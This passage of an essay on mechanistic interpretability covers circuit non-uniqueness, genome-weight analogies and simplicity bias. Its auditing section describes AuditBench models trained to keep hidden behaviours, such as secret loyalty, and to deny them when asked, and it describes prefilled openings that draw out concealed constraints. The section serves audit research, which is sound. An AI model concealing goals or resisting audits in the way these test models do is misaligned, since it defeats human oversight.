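Even when a circuit passes its test perfectly, other circuits may also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to try every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. A network can do this by checking for "x or y" and ruling out "both", or by checking for "x without y" and "y without x". The six-weight network described earlier uses the second method when its inputs are 0 or 1.

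The researchers first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for a logical meaning for each neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If the cut-off for "on" is 0.2, the neuron computes "x or y", but if it is 0.6, the neuron computes "x and y". The reading chosen for one neuron limits the possible readings of later neurons, but each circuit still had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

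Many of these probably differ only in small ways. The second method's results are therefore more troubling, because it starts from a definite algorithm and uses a causal test. The researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change to a group of neurons, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed with a perfect score, and together they fitted the network in 159 different places.

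As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and nobody can run such a complete search on a language model. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

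### Rival explanations or equivalent ones?

Some differences between explanations are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so there can't be only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues against looking for one true way to divide up a network, since biologists and neuroscientists routinely use several descriptions for different purposes. The Clock and Pizza methods, for example, can count as one algorithm at a more abstract level.

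This doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict and control the network. That works as long as the explanations agree about the cases people care about, but two explanations that fit every tested input can still disagree about a new input.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, as induction heads do. The researchers ran an automatic search for circuits several times on common tokens and several times on rare ones, and found 75 circuits in total. The circuits differed in their connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, so the models seemed to handle rare tokens differently.

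But the connections that seemed specific to rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between the groups also had little effect on the result. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different parts of the model, and the same tests detected the difference. The search seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections each time.

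The result depended on cutting every connection outside the circuit. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of every part in the circuit. Keeping them raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between the circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the type of ablation and the scoring measure, using only settings from published software. Just under half of the 15,840 combinations produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections, and agreement in what they did was barely above chance. Of the resulting descriptions, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. This disagreement matters because European Union law requires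 companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and such a document is of little use if a second analyst would write a different one.

Some of this disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour was, compared with 38% for random circuits.

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou's team changed the inputs and kept the method, while Mahale changed the method. If Miller and colleagues are right, changing the method also changes what the circuit has to do, so some of Mahale's circuits may differ and still be correct. An auditor would still have to say what a given circuit was required to do, and the evidence covers one task in one small model.

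### Finding behaviour that someone has hidden

An explanation is also useful if it reveals something that questioning the model doesn't. *AuditBench* (2026) tests this with 56 language models. Researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to the regulation of AI, and not to admit it when asked directly. An AI agent then investigates the model with different sets of tools.

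The agent did best with tools that used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, and that needed only its answers. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped. The training method also made a large difference. Behaviour learned from invented documents was easier to uncover than behaviour learned from examples of it, and better training against admitting the behaviour made it harder for the agent to uncover.

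This is a fair test of what the tools now add for an automated auditor, though a human expert might get more out of the internal tools. Questioning reveals only what the auditor's prompts bring out, and those prompts may never include a secret trigger like the one in the insecure-code experiments.

An auditor can get a model to reveal a secret it otherwise withholds by writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested this on a model with a coded secret constraint on its answers, and openings such as "Decoding the secret side constraint reveals:" drew out the secret almost perfectly. With other models, success depended heavily on the exact wording. Adding random noise inside the model as well, which might have disrupted its concealment, made the results worse for two of the models. To write such openings, an auditor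 must already know what kind of secret to look for.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Results like these have divided researchers over what to aim for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue full reverse engineering, but in late 2025 it announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for the safe arrival of highly capable AI, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests that researchers can run on today's models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. It still welcomes exploration out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result.

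Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simply adding a vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, summarising a podcast interview with Nanda, writes that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead" because Nanda sees no path to reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

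Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving his personal views in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, disagrees. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on in a model, and he counts the small circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers as progress. A reader of DeepMind's announcement made a related point about proxy tasks, arguing that a field that demands a practical test of every project may miss its most important discoveries. In the reader's view, Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful.

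The main objection to Gao's aim is that there is too much detail for a person to understand. One reader replied that a model absorbs much of the world's complexity, which no person could hold in mind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte of weights briefly enough for people to grasp, and notes that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. A weaker goal would be that a person could answer any specific question about the model, given enough time.

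On present evidence, DeepMind's approach is the better guide to what helps an auditor this year. But a proxy task can only test whether a tool finds things researchers already know about. Assurance that a model contains no unknown dangerous behaviour requires something closer to what Gao has in mind, and no current method provides that for a large model.

### Coverage by size of model

Researchers have explained much more of small networks than of large ones. The results below use different measures, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The largest language model that anyone has completely decomposed, apart from its embedding, has 67 million weights, and the embedding holds more than half of them.

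| Network and number of weights | Source | Part explained | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113; 227,000 | Nanda and colleagues | Formulas for 433 of 512 neurons | Loss rises by 3% when the formulas replace the neurons | The other 79 neurons |
| One-layer language model; 2.9 million | Turner and colleagues | Which connections between features matter | Loss rises from 3.38 to 3.45 with 15% of connections | What most of the remaining 50 million connections do |
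| Four-layer language model; 67 million | Bushnaq and colleagues | 24 matrices, as about 10,000 pieces | Needed pieces alone match the model after 12% of its training | The embedding; how most pieces work together |
| GPT-2 small; about 124 million | Wang and colleagues | 26 heads that choose between two names | 87% of the margin, with one kind of ablation | The MLP layers; why the model predicts a name |
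| Qwen3-32B; about 32 billion | Cammarata | The main job of each neuron pole | About 90% have one, by the auditor's own judgement | What neurons do in combination |
| Claude 3 Sonnet; not published | Templeton and colleagues | Activations halfway through the model | At least 65% of the variance | How the model computes and uses them |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku; not published | Lindsey and colleagues | Single prompts | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of those tried | Most of the mechanisms, even on those prompts |

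## The comparison with genes and adult traits

People can read all of an organism's DNA, or all of a network's weights, without knowing why they lead to a particular result. Several writers have compared the two for different purposes. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah (2021) looks to biology for research ideas, and warns that the article is a rough note full of speculative analogies. Lillicrap and Kording use the comparison to advise neuroscientists. They conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be much easier to understand than the resulting connections, because training code is much easier to understand than trained weights.

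Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison with genes as a warning. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, their book compares engineers' understanding of weights to parents' understanding of genes. Parents know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), scientists would struggle to predict a person's behaviour from a DNA sequence, and engineers know even less about how weights lead to behaviour. The claim about scientists is more interesting, because parents' ignorance is little evidence of what experts could find out.

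### Genes and parts of a network

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a particular molecule, usually a protein. Humans have about 20,000 of them. Hyperdimensional's *Learning to Love the Inscrutable* gives insulin as an example of a short route from gene to effect, since one gene encodes a protein that the body turns into insulin. Such cases are exceptions. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes three complications that apply to most traits, and each has a rough counterpart in neural networks.

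Most traits are polygenic, meaning they depend on many differences in DNA, each with a tiny effect. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons in a language model before it got a fact wrong.

Most DNA differences also affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Hyperdimensional's example is a fruit-fly gene named "wingless" because flies with a mutation in it failed to grow wings. Researchers later found that the same gene in mice can cause cancer when it mutates. Olah compares pleiotropy to polysemantic neurons, and the fly gene fits Cammarata's side of that dispute. Its protein is a signal between cells that influences how they grow and specialise, so its effects on wings and tumours have something in common. Single weights match pleiotropy more closely than neurons do, since each weight in the tiny language model affected many virtual weights.

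Finally, the effect of one DNA difference can depend on which others are present, which biologists call epistasis. Sloan (2025), in *How the universe stores information*, gives the joking example of a gene for a cute nose that works only alongside three other genes and a protein made by yet another. Backup heads create a similar dependence in networks, where removing the name movers has a much larger effect if the backups are gone too. Single weights also interact. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, changing its incoming weights doesn't change the network's output.

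Olah also compares the positions in a text that a transformer processes to the cells in a body. Nearly all the cells have the same DNA, but they differ in which genes are active. Similarly, a transformer uses the same weights at every position, but the activations differ between positions.

These matches don't form one consistent mapping, however. Within one article, Olah compares weights with DNA, and both neurons and features with genes. That is harmless in a list of research ideas, but anyone who bases an argument on the comparison has to specify which version they are using.

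### Predicting height

Height is a good example of how far prediction can get without a mechanism. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 5.4 million people. They found about 12,000 common DNA variants associated with being taller or shorter. A simple way to use such variants is to add them up:

score = Σ_i β_i · n_i

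where n_i is the number of copies of variant i that a person has (0, 1 or 2) and β_i is the estimated difference in height per copy. Among people of European ancestry, the variants account for about 40% of the variation in height. If people in a group typically differ from the average by 7 cm, predictions this good would still typically be wrong by 7 × √0.6, or about 5.4 cm. In people of other ancestries, the variants account for only 10% to 20% of the variation.

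The values of β_i come from correlations. For most of the variants, nobody has traced the steps that link them to height, and many probably don't affect it themselves but lie close to a DNA difference that does. The score also covers only differences between people, so a gene that is identical in everyone adds nothing to it, even if nobody could grow without that gene.

Network researchers have a large advantage because they can run a model and get its exact output, while no one can compute an adult's traits from a genome. But to predict outputs for untried inputs, network researchers often rely on correlations too. For example, Zhang and colleagues' predictor of misaligned answers is much like a height score, because it predicts an outcome without explaining it.

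Biologists now use neural networks, which are themselves hard to interpret, to predict what a difference in DNA will do. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, trained on vast amounts of genomic data. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that such models will probably be useful, but that a black box will never satisfy people who want to understand how the genome works.

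### Many weights, one function

The comparison also has a mathematical form. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define a parameter–function map, which takes each setting θ of a network's weights to the function f_θ that the network then computes:

M: θ ↦ f_θ

In biology, the genotype–phenotype map takes an organism's genes to its observable traits. Like the map from weights to functions, it takes many starting points to the same result. Genotypes that produce the same phenotype form a neutral set, so called because natural selection does not favour one member over another. All the weight settings that give the same function also form a neutral set. The swaps and rescalings of the six-weight network, for example, produce other settings in the same set.

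For a single artificial neuron, the whole map fits in a small table. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, x and y, that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x + w₂y + b is greater than 0, and otherwise 0. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings:

| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, including "x and y", "x or y" and "not x" | 1 each |
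| "Exactly one of x and y", its opposite, and "not both" | 0 |

Two of the 16 functions are constant, so a function picked at random is constant 12.5% of the time. Randomly picked weights produce a constant function 59% of the time, because the neutral sets of those two functions are so large.

The same small change can affect two networks with identical behaviour differently, depending on where their settings lie within the neutral set. For example, a neuron with the setting (0, 0, 0) or (1, 0, −1), written in the order w₁, w₂, b, always outputs 0. If w₂ rises by 1, the neuron with the first setting computes "y", but the neuron with the second computes "x and y".

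Mitchell and Cheney describe a similar effect in evolution. Because organisms tolerate many mutations, these can build up in a population with little visible effect. New combinations of them can later produce new traits, so this tolerance makes it easier for a species to evolve.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that large networks also favour simple functions. They start from a limit, which Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018, on how often random inputs to a map can produce a particular result. Applied to a network with random weights, it becomes

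P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability of getting the function f, and K(f) is that function's complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit on P(f) about a thousandfold.

Nobody can calculate this kind of complexity exactly, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how far a compression method can shorten the list of outputs. The argument shows only that if some results are far more common than others, the common ones must be simple. It doesn't prove that a given map has such a bias. The limit had already worked well for a biological map, the one from RNA sequences to the shapes the molecules fold into.

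To see whether networks have such a bias, Valle Pérez and colleagues used one with seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and a single output of 0 or 1. It has 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a rule with no adjustable constants:

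P(r-th most common function) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

By this rule, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, whereas it would appear once in 3 × 10^38 if all functions were equally likely. All the common functions had low complexity. When the researchers trained the network on functions of different complexity, it made more errors on unseen inputs for the more complex ones. Using 1,000 photographs, they also found a strong correlation between a function's probability and its simplicity in a four-layer image network with random weights.

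This could explain why networks with more weights than training examples don't simply memorise. Imagine that someone draws random weights again and again until a network gets every training example right. A theorem from learning theory limits its expected error ε on new examples:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples, P(U) is the chance that a single draw fits them all, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. With 1,001 yes-or-no examples and a δ of 5%, if all functions were equally likely, P(U) would be 2^−1001 and the limit would be 51%, no better than guessing. If instead the correct function is simple and the bias raises P(U) to e^−100, the limit falls to about 10%, even though P(U) is still tiny.

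### Does the bias explain training?

Developers train networks with gradient updates rather than by drawing weights at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that this training still picks roughly evenly from the weight settings that fit the data, and much of the later dispute is about this assumption. If it is right, a network's design mostly explains why it generalises; otherwise, the update rule must itself favour solutions that generalise.

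In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared gradient-trained networks with random ones that happened to fit the same examples. Wider networks did better on new data, which they attribute to gradient training rather than to the design. Greater depth harmed both kinds of network similarly, so they attribute that effect to the design. They used at most 32 examples, because drawing random weights until they fit many examples takes far too long.

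Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this problem with a counting method from physics. Their networks learned to classify pictures of digits or clothes and had roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. The method changes a few weights at a time and keeps an estimate of how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. It is less likely to move to combinations with higher estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

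The advantage of gradient training over this most common result generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. That would reconcile Peleg and Hein's findings with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and found that, in many of their models, typical low-loss networks did about as well as carefully trained ones or better. With few examples, many poor functions fit the data, and the update rule helps to avoid them. More examples rule out most of the poor functions, so how training chooses among the rest matters less.

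Recent theory gives some support to the role of design. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives guarantees for deep ReLU networks whose weights are chosen uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the data. It extends earlier proofs to deep networks with continuous weights and to training data with some wrong labels.

The simplicity bias depends on details of the network's design, though. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites evidence that typical networks need ReLU to have it, and finds tasks on which networks with other nonlinear functions do better. The bias can therefore hurt performance on a particular task even though it helps on average.

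A result from 600 small images may not hold for a language model, which doesn't normally fit its pretraining text perfectly. Even a complete theory of the bias would explain only why training tends to find certain functions, not how a given set of weights computes one. Similarly, knowing that some body shapes evolve more easily than others doesn't explain how an embryo grows.

### Development

The comparison between genes and weights starts to fail because genes affect an adult's height or behaviour through years of development, starting in the embryo, whereas weights take part directly in every calculation a network makes. Setting one weight to zero can therefore change the network's next output.

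Mitchell and Cheney describe how an embryo begins to read its genome. A fertilised egg inherits proteins as well as DNA, and its DNA is packaged so that only some parts are accessible. Together, these determine which genes the cell uses. The resulting proteins, along with signals from other cells, then determine which genes the next generation of cells will use. The embryo therefore has to build the machinery that reads its genome while already using it, whereas a transformer's layers are all in place before it receives its first token.

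The genome also contains no instructions for how proteins fold or how tension shapes a membrane, because these follow from the physics of the materials. Molecular noise adds variation, so genetically identical animals differ even when researchers raise them in almost identical conditions. By contrast, a network with fixed weights gives the same output probabilities for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, so researchers can measure the effect of an ablation on a single prompt.

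Training is a better counterpart to development, because each stage builds on the last. For example, Cammarata's neuron went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". But if training corresponds to development, the trained weights correspond to the adult, and something else has to correspond to the genome.

### Access to the weights

Olah considers access to all the weights a major advantage of interpretability over neuroscience. Interpretability has a similar advantage over genetics. A researcher can copy a model, change any part of it and run it on 100,000 sentences. Geneticists can read and edit DNA too, but they have to wait for the organism to grow, and they face strict limits on experiments with people.

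If Anyone Builds It argues that biologists know more about their subject than interpretability researchers know about AI. Its standard for full understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Biochemistry often falls well short of this standard, for instance when researchers can say only that a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. The page puts interpretability at less than a thousandth of the standard, but notes that this figure was not calculated. It attributes biology's lead partly to the field being older and better funded.

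There is no common measure of who knows more, but modularity is a plausible reason why organisms might be easier to understand than their complexity suggests. Mitchell and Cheney cite research in which evolved networks became modular when connections were penalised. Lillicrap and Kording also mention that strong modularity might make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks. Ordinary training doesn't limit the number of connections. When OpenAI's researchers limited it in their weight-sparse transformers, the circuits for simple tasks became much smaller.

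Sparse models might also let researchers use some of biology's methods. Geneticists look for motifs, which are small, recurring patterns of genes that regulate one another. Olah found similar motifs in image-recognition networks but notes that many of the standard methods assume few connections, so they don't transfer easily to ordinary weights.

### The genomic bottleneck

A model's weights can also take up far more space than a genome. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit for human DNA at 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), much of which is redundant. At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-32B takes up about 64 gigabytes, or 85 times as much.

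The gap between the genome and the brain is larger still. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by common estimates, about 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need about 3.6 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Researchers call this limit the genomic bottleneck. DNA can't list every connection in a brain, so it must contain more compact rules for growing one, and experience has to supply much of the detail. Koulakov and colleagues (2021) imitated the bottleneck with a small network that generates the weights of a much larger one. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*, the practical aim of the laboratory's researchers is to build behaviour into AI systems to give them a head start on learning.

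### Is the training code the real genome?

The genome resembles training code more than it resembles weights, in both size and role. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide a network into principles and parameters. The principles are the architecture, loss and learning rule, which people can write down and teach. The parameters come from the data. In a person, genes would supply most of the principles, and the strengths of the brain's connections would be the parameters.

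They doubt that anyone will find a short description of the parameters. Perfect play at noughts and crosses needs only three rules, but no one has reduced Go to a book of instructions. Much knowledge of the world consists of miscellaneous details. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system has to store them. Researchers who tried to compress image-recognition networks could not easily get below about 100,000 weights, and people could not make sense of even those.

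The argument is convincing for facts but weaker for the mechanisms that use them. An induction head, for example, works on any tokens and takes only a few sentences to describe. Interpretability researchers have found several such mechanisms since Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019. A description of a language model might therefore need a long list of facts and a much shorter account of how the model retrieves and combines them, though nobody has shown that this account would be short enough to read.

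Training code also differs from the genome in how it was made and what it contains. People wrote the code, which is largely why they understand it. Evolution produced the genome by trial and error, much as training produces weights. The genome holds a good deal of knowledge about the world, enough for a spider to build a web without lessons, while training code contains almost nothing about the subjects a model will learn. Mitchell and Cheney also point out that developers train each new model from scratch, whereas every animal inherits what evolution encoded in its ancestors. Fine-tuning an existing model is closer to the biological case because it starts from inherited weights.

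The table sets the three side by side:

| | Genome | Weights | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Evolution | Training | Engineers |
| Size | Under 1 gigabyte | Tens of gigabytes for a model like Qwen3-32B | A few pages |
| How it affects behaviour | Through development and learning | Directly | Through training |
| How well people understand it | Partly | Partly | Well |

As a third candidate, Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to a generative model, specifically an autoencoder that compresses pictures of horses into short codes and can produce new horse pictures from such codes. Evolution acts as the encoder, the genome is the compressed code, and development is the decoder. They prefer this to the popular picture of the genome as a blueprint, because distinct parts of the genome don't correspond to distinct parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond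 to parts of a building.

Their account also addresses how breeders can change one trait alone even if most DNA variants affect many traits. Suppose variant A adds 1 unit to height and 1 to weight, while variant B adds 1 to height and subtracts 1 from weight. Selecting both raises height by 2 and leaves weight unchanged. Some image generators allow the same kind of control, so a user can change a face's age without adding glasses. Like breeders, researchers who want to make a narrow change to a language model may change other behaviours too, as emergent misalignment shows.

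The comparison has a weak point, because it matches the genome to two things that an autoencoder keeps separate. Mitchell and Cheney describe DNA both as the compressed code and as a network whose weights evolution has set. In an autoencoder, the code consists of activations and is different for every picture, while the weights stay fixed and hold what the pictures have in common. Differences between two people's DNA therefore fit the description of DNA as code, but the DNA that all people share is better described as weights.

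No part of a neural network corresponds to the genome in every respect, and the most useful choice depends on the question. Lillicrap and Kording ask what people could hope to write down and teach, and for that question the training code is the right counterpart. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a product of blind optimisation that its makers can't interpret, so the weights are a better match for their purpose. But their point doesn't depend on the comparison. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers who had both the training data and the means to run the model, and this is more direct evidence about weights than any fact about DNA.
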